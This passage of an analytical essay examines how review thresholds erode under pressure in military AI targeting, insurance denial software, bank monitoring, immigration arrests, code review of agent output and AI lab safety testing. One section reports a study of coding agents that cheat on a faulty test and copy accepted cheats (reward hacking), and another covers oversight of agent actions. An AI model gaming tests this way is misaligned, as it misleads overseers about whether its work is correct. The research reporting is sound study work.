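In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that critics who blamed AI within days of the strike were wrong. The article's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said the base was probably a "deliberate target", one that analysts had selected long before the war and military lawyers had been able to examine. Human reviewers would also have looked at it in the last day or two before the strike.

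Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers commonly requested such a comparison only after noticing something odd. Reviewers with outdated information most needed the comparison but were the least likely to request it, because they had little reason to suspect anything.

Bloomberg gave a different account in September. Citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, it reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates these findings, since overreliance on AI is a failing of its users. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes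 Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

The two accounts agree more than their headlines suggest. According to Semafor's sources, people left the database entry uncorrected. A recommender that draws on that database would then propose the school as a naval building, and officers who trusted the proposal would have no new reason to check it. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that person could still have relied too heavily on the recommender.

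The accounts disagree about whether the school would have been safe without Maven. Semafor's sources imply that it would not, because the base was already on the list. Bloomberg's account suggests that officers let the software do work that used to take analysts hours, and that analysts might have found the mistake in that time. Maven may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets commanders could strike. If they had been able to strike only 100 on the first day, they would probably have begun with the high-tier targets, and somebody might have updated the school's entry before it was hit. This is conjecture, but it does not require the software to have misread anything.

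Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on what investigators concluded because it is the later of the two and draws on people who took part in the inquiry. Semafor's explanation of how the entry reached the list remains plausible. To measure Maven's contribution, investigators would need its logs, including records of what it recommended, whether the warning about old data appeared beside the recommendation, and how long the reviewer looked.

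Palantir presents its software as a way to protect civilians, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes this as a focus of the company's current message in Washington. In a November statement to Airwars and The Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. Faster access to accurate intelligence could well spare civilians, but the statement includes no figures and no explanation of what happened in Minab.

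The staff cuts also remove a check that becomes more necessary when software recommends targets faster, because staff who look for civilians have less reason to hurry than those who supply targets. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had been moving towards carrying out a plan to reduce civilian deaths until Trump administration officials sidelined it in 2025. Experts told its reporters that strikes now face limited scrutiny before they begin.

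### The unpublished inquiry

By March 11, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had happened (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On October 23, EconoTimes reported that the inquiry was still unpublished.

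Cohen also reports that by early July nobody had ordered the last of the three standard phases of damage assessment for the Minab strike. In that phase, analysts thoroughly review satellite images and other intelligence, and the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries it out after a notable strike. Central Command had also restricted access to the inquiry's interviews, although commanders who were still bombing Iran might have learned from them.

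One US official told CNN that the inquiry had replaced the third phase and that the two could not run together. CNN's other sources disagreed, saying that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of what had happened a year earlier. The agency's third-phase review of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had then contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job.

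If that explanation is correct, the independent measure disappeared because it had worked. The agency was only partly independent, since it had supplied the outdated data on Minab and would partly have been reviewing its own mistake. But Central Command now holds the only full account of an error it was involved in, much as the American headquarters in Vietnam controlled the estimates others could use to judge its body count.

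Trump told Fox News in July that it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had caused the strike. He also said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. AP (2026), which independently reconstructed the attack, noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final official account.

### Central Command's new checks

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This check would run whether or not a reviewer was already suspicious, and it might well have found the school in Minab.

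A better warning would address only part of what went wrong. The databases already carried warnings that their information was old, and according to CNN, commanders set these aside because they wanted targets quickly. They could do the same with a better warning unless somebody had the authority to hold the strike until a person had dealt with it.

The new checks could also increase the pressure on reviewers. If software verifies each entry in seconds, commanders may expect longer target lists, and reviewers may take the absence of an alert as proof that a site is safe to bomb. A school that appears in no public listing would then be in more danger than before. Shanahan warned in March of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review", a risk that applies to software that checks targets as well as software that proposes them.

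No public figures show how many entries the new checks have flagged, how many strikes Central Command has cancelled as a result, or how often commanders have overridden the checks. A useful first test would be to run the checks on the target list as it stood on February 27, the day before the war, and see whether they flag the school and how many other entries they flag. If they flagged half the list, commanders in a hurry would have a strong reason to ignore the flags.

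## AI recommendations in insurance, banking and immigration

American insurers, banks and immigration authorities have had to give some of their records to senators, prosecutors and people who sued for them, so outsiders can follow their decision thresholds more closely than those of armies, which can usually keep their targeting records secret. The pressure did not always have the same effect. Health insurers had money to gain from refusing claims, and some made refusals quicker. A bank with too few investigators set its software to flag fewer suspicious transactions.

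### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, keeps a list of the tests and procedures it will pay for, by illness. A program called PxDx proposes refusing claims that do not match the list, and Cigna's doctors sign the refusals in batches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from internal records that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds.

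As these accounts describe it, PxDx applies a fixed list and is not trained on data, so it is an AI recommender only in the broad sense that it proposes cases for a person to approve. The reviewer is in the same position as with a more sophisticated system. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and the reviewer's signature nominally met that requirement.

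Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, about 40 hours of work at the average speed. Former doctors said the scorecard's figures counted only refusals, though it was not a refusal quota. If a system sends reviewers only proposed refusals, a manager who counts the cases they clear is also counting their refusals.

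Before PxDx, the cost of reviewing claims protected patients. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that Cigna used to pay many small claims because examining them cost more than paying. Former executives put the cost of processing a refusal at up to a few hundred dollars. This cost corresponds to the reviewer's time, k, in the threshold formula, and PxDx reduced it to almost nothing. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. No insurer would pay a doctor to study a file to save $135, but signing refusals in batches made it worthwhile, and Cigna added the test.

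Muney said the list identified care that was unneeded or even harmful, which Cigna had a right not to pay for. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, found the explanation about faster payment implausible because Cigna had already been paying these claims, and the nerve-test estimate supports him.

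The number of wrong refusals is unknown. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. Two other members sued in California, alleging that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly, according to The Hospitalist.

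Cigna also timed decisions that required more thought. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 with a four-minute allowance for a *prior authorization*, an insurer's decision on whether to pay for care before the patient receives it. Some Cigna doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

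NaviHealth, a contractor for a different insurer, judged its staff by how closely they followed an algorithm's prediction. The company, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages nursing and rehabilitation after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans now cover more than half of the Americans in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. According to a lawsuit complaint described by The Hospitalist, the algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with a database of six million others.

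NaviHealth's case managers had a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the number of days an algorithm predicted, and later within 1%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports these figures from an investigation by the news site STAT. When case managers argued that a patient needed more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. *Denied by AI*, STAT's own account for the Online News Association, adds that staff who departed from the predictions risked losing their jobs.

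For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is twelve hours and 1% is four. STAT describes the 1% as an overall target, so several short stays could presumably offset one long one. But a case manager with twenty such patients would have had a total allowance of about three days, so if one patient needed an extra week, others would have had to leave early.

This target left staff less discretion than a quota for refusals, which at least lets them choose which cases to refuse. A case manager who accepted a wrong prediction scored better than one who corrected it, so the target rewarded overreliance. It also made comparing predicted and actual discharge dates an unreliable test of the algorithm's accuracy. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient leaves, the prediction looks correct whether or not the patient was well enough to go.

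The 16.6-day estimate comes from a real case reported by Ross and Herman of STAT. A NaviHealth doctor cited it in judging that a patient named Walter no longer needed nursing-home care, and the refusal to pay came two days later. Senate investigators describe what appears to be the same case, in which the refusal came on the patient's 17th day.

NaviHealth and UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide, and NaviHealth denied using it to decide coverage. A doctor may well have made each formal decision, but the target still gave staff a reason to treat the guide as an instruction.

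### Denial rates before and after automation

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by the staff of its Democratic majority, gives denial rates that insurers had not published. It covers requests to enter *post-acute care*, meaning nursing homes and specialised hospitals where people recover after a hospital stay. These are UnitedHealthcare's figures for its Medicare Advantage members:

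| Year | All requests denied | Post-acute care denied | Skilled nursing facilities denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.3% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | | 10.9% | |
| 2021 | | 16.3% | |
| 2022 | 7.6% | 22.7% | 12.6% |

UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate hardly changed, so anyone who watched only that figure would have missed a ninefold rise in denials for nursing facilities. The company began moving these reviews to NaviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year of that arrangement.

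AI's part in the ninefold rise is an inference, though the timing points to nH Predict. The table counts requests for admission, while the best-documented use of nH Predict was to limit stays after admission. A company presentation from January 2022 says that a NaviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the algorithm did not decide admissions and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

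The evidence is more direct for another UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In early tests, reviews became faster and the denial rate rose, although people still made the denials. Minutes of an April 2021 meeting attribute the rise to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". This explanation may be right, since better evidence should change some decisions. To check it, reviewers would have to examine the additional denials without seeing what the tool had proposed. The committee tentatively approved the tool in May 2021.

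Other insurers' records show that denials can rise for reasons unrelated to software. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The increase followed training sessions that stressed the cost of such care and gave reviewers strategies for explaining denials. The investigators could not establish how far Humana used automation. At CVS, the denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but requests that needed prior authorization grew by 57.5% while membership grew by about 40%, so more requests per member were subject to review.

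Insurers concentrated on this kind of care because of the savings. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home. CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, while denying 225,000 such claims had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. It shelved a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

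### What reversals on appeal can show

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* studied 19 insurers' decisions on nursing facility care from June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed only 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Critics often treat the reversal rate as an error rate, although it covers only the denials that were appealed.

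Of every 1,000 denials, then, 180 led to an appeal and 171 of those appeals succeeded. The other 820 denials might all have been right or all wrong, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, and 171 of those patients appealed, as did nine whose denials were correct. The reversal rate would be 95%, although only 25% of denials were wrong. The reversal rate overstates the error rate whenever people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But some wrongly denied patients are too ill or confused to appeal, so the reversal rate leaves out their cases.

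Comparing types of care shows that the headline rate can be misleading. The first three columns of the table use the inspector general's findings, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last two are derived from the first three.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed | Reversed denials per 100 requests |
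|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 2 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 7 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 8 |

Denials of nursing facility care are by far the most likely to be overturned on appeal, but a patient who requests a long-term care hospital is about four times as likely as one who requests a nursing facility to receive a denial that the insurer later reverses.

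An insurer may reverse a denial because conceding is cheaper, so a reversal does not prove that the denial was wrong. KFF points out that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for nursing facilities, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either nearly all of those denials were wrong, or the company was conceding appeals almost automatically. Both would be troubling, because patients who did not appeal got no coverage.

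A sample of all denials gives a better estimate because it includes people who never appealed. The inspector general examined such a sample in an earlier audit of 2019 decisions, which the Senate report cites, and concluded that insurers should have approved 13% of the requests they had denied. That audit covered every kind of care and predates most of UnitedHealthcare's rise in denials, so it does not measure the error rate under NaviHealth.

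NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the 2024 data. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for organisations that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Those differences could reflect different patients, and the inspector general did not attribute them to an algorithm.

Medicare's rules for 2024 already allowed insurers to refuse post-acute care only when the patient did not meet traditional Medicare's criteria. In 2026 the agency that runs Medicare began a pilot to collect denial figures for each type of service, and it expects to require them from 2027. KFF thinks the data will take several years to appear. Traditional Medicare, which rarely required prior authorization, is now testing AI tools to carry it out for a few services.

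### A bank that could not handle its alerts

US Bank raised its threshold for flagging transactions because it was short of staff. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and US Bank used software called SearchSpace to find them. One part of the software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, and another applied fixed rules. Investigators examined the alerts and decided which to report. The bank's parent company agreed to a detailed statement of facts in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, so the main events are not in dispute.

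The bank set the scoring system to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of flagging everything above a chosen level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most. With a fixed number of alerts, a transaction could escape review even if it was as suspicious as one flagged the year before, because more suspicious transactions had filled the list.

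The number of investigators limited how many cases the bank could review, and no one had to meet a quota of reports. The bank had between 25 and 32 investigators for most of the period, and more than $340 billion in assets by 2012. In late 2009 the officer in charge of money-laundering controls warned that the number of reports would be 47% higher that year than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff. In June 2013 the software flagged over 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

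Managers said they wanted investigators to concentrate on alerts from the fixed rules, which more often led to a report. That is a reasonable defence of part of this policy, but it does not justify capping the most productive rules as well. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives the reports, concluded that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people.

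### Testing below the cutoff

The bank knew what it was missing because each month its staff investigated a small sample of alerts that fell just below the cutoff, as if the software had flagged them. This measures marginal precision almost directly, since it shows what the bank would find in the next few alerts if it lowered the threshold.

By October 2009, 17 of 47 alerts just below the cutoffs had led to a report, or 36%, though the bank's own memo gave the rate as 26%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests wrote that the rate over the past year had been between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. Staff wanted to lower the cutoffs but had nobody to work on the extra alerts.

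In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The official minutes recorded the reason as that most of the suspicious customers would eventually rise above the cutoff anyway, but in the small sample behind that claim, fewer than half did. According to the agreed facts, the bank actually stopped because the tests kept finding high rates of suspicious activity and it lacked the resources to respond.

A new officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts soon after arriving in 2012. In February 2013 staff replaced it with a score cutoff chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The bank appeared to have a threshold based on risk, but it investigated roughly as many cases as before.

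Regulators later made the bank re-examine several six-month periods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), this produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth $719 million. That is about nine reports per 100 alerts, far below the rates in the tests. The review also covered Western Union transfers and high-risk customers, which may explain some of the difference, but the model of cutoffs also predicts a lower rate when an organisation searches further down a ranked list. A test just below the cutoff can show that the cutoff is too high, but not how far to lower it.

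The government's documents give different counts of the late reports caused by the alert caps. The complaint links 987 to the caps, while FinCEN attributes 1,528 to suppressed alerts. A report shows only that the bank found a transaction suspicious, not that a crime occurred. Neither point weakens the finding that managers knew the threshold was too high and did not lower it.

They also hid the caps from the bank's regulator, which had repeatedly warned against limiting monitoring to suit the number of staff available. In 2013 the officer who had warned about staffing in 2009, and who no longer ran the programme, called it "smoke and mirrors". The parent company, U.S. Bancorp (2018), said it regretted the failures, accepted responsibility and had greatly increased its staff. It paid $613 million in total. FinCEN later penalised an official, Mr. LaFontaine, whom subordinates and regulators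 had warned about the caps.

### Three thousand arrests a day

The Brennan Center's *Despite Budget Surge, ICE Fails to Make the Country Safer* (2026) reports that the Trump administration set its agencies a target of at least 3,000 immigrant arrests a day inside the country, more than seven times the average in Trump's first term. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did not reach the target, but arrests rose steeply.

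*One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) compares January 2026 with the second half of 2024, using ICE records that a lawsuit forced the agency to release. Arrests that led to detention increased by a factor of 4.4. Arrests increased by a factor of 8.7 for people without criminal convictions, doubled for people with nonviolent convictions, and rose 37% for people with violent convictions. These figures imply that people without convictions went from about 40% of arrests to between 70% and 80%, and made up at least four in five of the additional arrests.

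ICE enforces civil immigration law, and a person can be in the country unlawfully without having committed a crime, so an arrest of someone without a conviction is not necessarily a false positive. But the administration said it was going after "the worst of the worst", and the figures show that the agency was accepting much weaker cases than that.

When the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published leaked figures showing that 73% of ICE detainees had no conviction, a Homeland Security spokesperson called its data "made up", according to The Week. ICE's own records later supported the general finding. Roll Call's *As ICE arrests increased, a higher portion had no U.S. criminal* (2026) used them to calculate that 36.5% of the people ICE arrested in Trump's first year back in office had convictions, 29.8% faced charges, and about a third had neither.

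Blair and Hausman attribute the change to policy. Under President Biden, ICE often declined to take people from local jails if they did not meet its priorities, such as a conviction for certain crimes. The new administration dropped those priorities, which was a rule change rather than threshold drift.

The end of priorities allowed officers to arrest people without convictions, but it does not explain why they went out to find so many. Transfers from jails and prisons roughly doubled, whereas arrests elsewhere rose elevenfold. Some of those arrests took place at immigration courts and at scheduled appointments in ICE offices, where officers did not have to search for people. ICE had said that nearly half a million removable immigrants had convictions, so it had not run out of them, but they were presumably harder to find. Campbell's employment office shows the same preference for easy cases,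 and police officers in New York faced similar pressure to produce activity.

Arrest numbers in 2026 allow a rough check on whether volume mattered once the priorities no longer applied. Arrests fell after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis in January, and by summer the White House was pressing for 2,000 arrests a day, according to CBS News' *ICE arrested a record number of people without criminal records* (2026).

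| | Six weeks after January 24 | July |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests per day | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Without a criminal record, per day | about 420 | more than 800 |
| Share without a criminal record | 42% | just over half |

The figures for the first period and the July arrest total come from two Washington Post analyses published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the second in August. About two-thirds of the additional daily arrests were of people without a record, compared with 42% of the earlier arrests. A lower threshold under renewed pressure would produce this shift. The end of priorities cannot explain it, because that happened more than a year earlier. Tactics, staffing or the places where officers worked may also have changed between March and July, so the comparison is evidence that the target had an effect, but not proof.

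AI's part in this rise is only an inference. Software that ranks people or addresses could help officers fill a daily target, much as Lavender supplied the next name on its list. But the arrest totals do not show whether software suggested any of the people arrested, and abandoning priorities and waiting at courthouses could have produced the same pattern without it. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need to know where officers got the name and address for each arrest, and what else they had checked before they set out.

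## Software review and safety testing at AI companies

Software companies keep better records of their decisions than most police forces or immigration agencies. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, a set of edits that a colleague reviews and either merges into the program or sends back. The record shows how many lines changed, how long the review took, what the reviewer wrote and whether anyone later undid the change. The reviewer's decision threshold is the evidence she wants before merging the edits, such as a careful reading or a passed test.

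AI coding agents, which write code and run commands with little supervision, have increased the number of changes people have to read. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, found that the share of GitHub projects coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let software approve the agent's steps ship about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may exist because the most productive teams adopted the setting first.

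If the same reviewers spend the same hours on 25% more changes, each change gets 20% less time. If the changes are also 25% longer, each line gets 36% less. Suppose a team reviews 40 changes a week, four of them have a serious defect, and reviewers catch three. At 50 changes a week, five have a defect. If having less time lowers the share they catch from 75% to 60%, the number of defects that reach users doubles from one to two a week, though output rose only 25%.

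That example is hypothetical. Anthropic's figures measure how much people use agents and how much they ship, but not how long anyone reads the code or how many defects turn up later. The figures are therefore evidence of throughput pressure but not of threshold drift.

A company could look for drift in its own records by tracking, over time, the minutes of review per hundred changed lines, the share of changes merged without comment, and the share that later needed repair. Each figure could shift for innocent reasons, since a good change may need no comment and agents may be taking on simpler work. Comparing changes of similar size and difficulty would give more convincing evidence, and planting a few known defects to see who notices them would strengthen it further.

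### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic has run a similar test on a smaller, far more frequent decision. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and the company's August 2026 article reports 97%. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either number, so the difference is not evidence that people became less careful.

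A high acceptance rate may only mean that the agent makes good proposals. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, 30 of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, and says they may examine plans more closely. They probably do, but the gap between 3% and 39% does not measure inattention. A user can reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job another way, whereas she is unlikely to care how the agent lists files.

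To separate good proposals from inattention, someone has to insert a proposal known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. The company also gave the same commands to auto mode, its software for approving or blocking an agent's actions. The first three counts below follow from Anthropic's totals, and the last is what remains:

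| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the software caught 89%. If a tester had also checked every command the software allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the software alone.

For these testers, a high approval rate reflected inattention. Developers working on their own programs might do better, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a tired developer at work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because people who trust auto mode can leave its agents running for longer.

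Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The decline could reflect threshold drift within a session, but it would also fit the laboratory finding that people miss rare targets. Anthropic did not report varying deadlines or setting a quota, so the experiment concerns the number of requests, not pressure to get through them.

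### Rules that approve in advance

Many users stop answering approval requests. Anthropic's earlier usage data showed that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some experienced users had apparently stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole. That may be a better way to supervise when mistakes can be undone, but it catches irreversible ones, such as deleting a database, too late.

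As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

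Each of these rules is a deliberate change that the settings file records, but a user usually writes one when she is annoyed by a harmless request. If she responds to a harmless Python script by telling the agent to stop asking about Python scripts, the threshold she sets also applies to later scripts that she will never see, including one that deletes her customers' records.

Auto mode has a threshold too, and Anthropic has published the trade-off behind it. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders the actions it flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%.

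Anthropic chose to accept more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions, reasoning that people who are interrupted too often turn the checks off. It concludes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had no checks and arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request. The testers' results suggest that few users read every request carefully. The 17% rate of missed dangers comes from a sample of only 52, so the true rate could be well above or below that.

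Another comparison, from real sessions, is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages exclude sessions that the systems had not flagged, so the mode with the lower percentage is not necessarily safer. For example, if 1,000 sessions of each kind had led to 38 flags under manual approval and 100 in auto mode, both modes would have had two or three seriously harmful sessions.

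### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Automatic tests often check an agent's finished code as well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each agent a programming task with a visible test that expected an incorrect answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. To pass the test, an agent had to cheat by making its program return the incorrect answer.

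Agents based on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. After each round, a shared file listed every teammate's code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Chance did not decide which of these teams saw a cheat. A problem on which cheating was tempting could have produced both the first cheat and the later ones. In other experiments Vaid therefore planted the cheats, and the effect remained:

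| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is far higher than the 7% of cases in which the same model cheated when alone. Vaid traced most of a similar jump to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So part of the increase from 7% to 94% came from telling the agents what code would be accepted, before any of them had seen a teammate cheat.

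An accepted cheat could spread because agents take acceptance as permission or because the example shows them how to cheat. There is evidence for both. When a note in the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although agents saw the same code. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance than after it. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted in the file.

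Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In one experiment, seeing a cheat accepted made AI agents more likely to cheat again, but most of this effect disappeared with the conversation. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This differs from human teams, where staff who have normalised a poor practice pass it on to newcomers.

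Vaid did not vary the time available, the workload or any quota in the 17 experiments, so they cannot show that throughput pressure makes agents cheat. But no correct program could be accepted, so the agents' situation resembled having a quota that is impossible to meet honestly. Agents seemed to respond to this impossibility. In teams of seven, none cheated when the file was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail. A direct test would give half the teams a deadline or a required number of accepted programs and keep everything else the same.

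The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may change with the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most tests in real projects are presumably sound. Still, a company that merges whatever passes its tests should expect agents to repeat a cheat that has worked once.

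### From months of testing to days

The companies that build these models also decide how much testing is enough before they release a new one. Here a false positive means releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, for example because it helps someone make a biological weapon.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 had days. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's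 *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeats the finding, but none of these summaries independently confirms it.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could let testers check for the same risks in much less time, and six months of testing may have been unusually long. A shorter testing period by itself is therefore weak evidence of a lower threshold.

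OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by having experts train a model further on dangerous material to find out what a determined person could get from it. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes examined an unfinished version of a model instead of the one released to the public. OpenAI answered that the versions were nearly identical and that there was no standard requirement for the extra training. The versions may well have been nearly identical, but outsiders would need to see results from the same tests on both to know.

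If OpenAI releases a model unless testers find a serious problem, giving testers less time makes release more likely, just as giving patent examiners fewer hours made them more likely to grant applications. The reports do not establish whether OpenAI followed this rule for o3, but their sources described a race with competitors, which would be consistent with it.

To measure what shorter testing misses, OpenAI could give a second team several months to test a model that the first team had tested in days, and count the serious problems that only the longer test found. It would have to do this for several models, because any one of them might have no serious problems to find.

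### When a rival releases first

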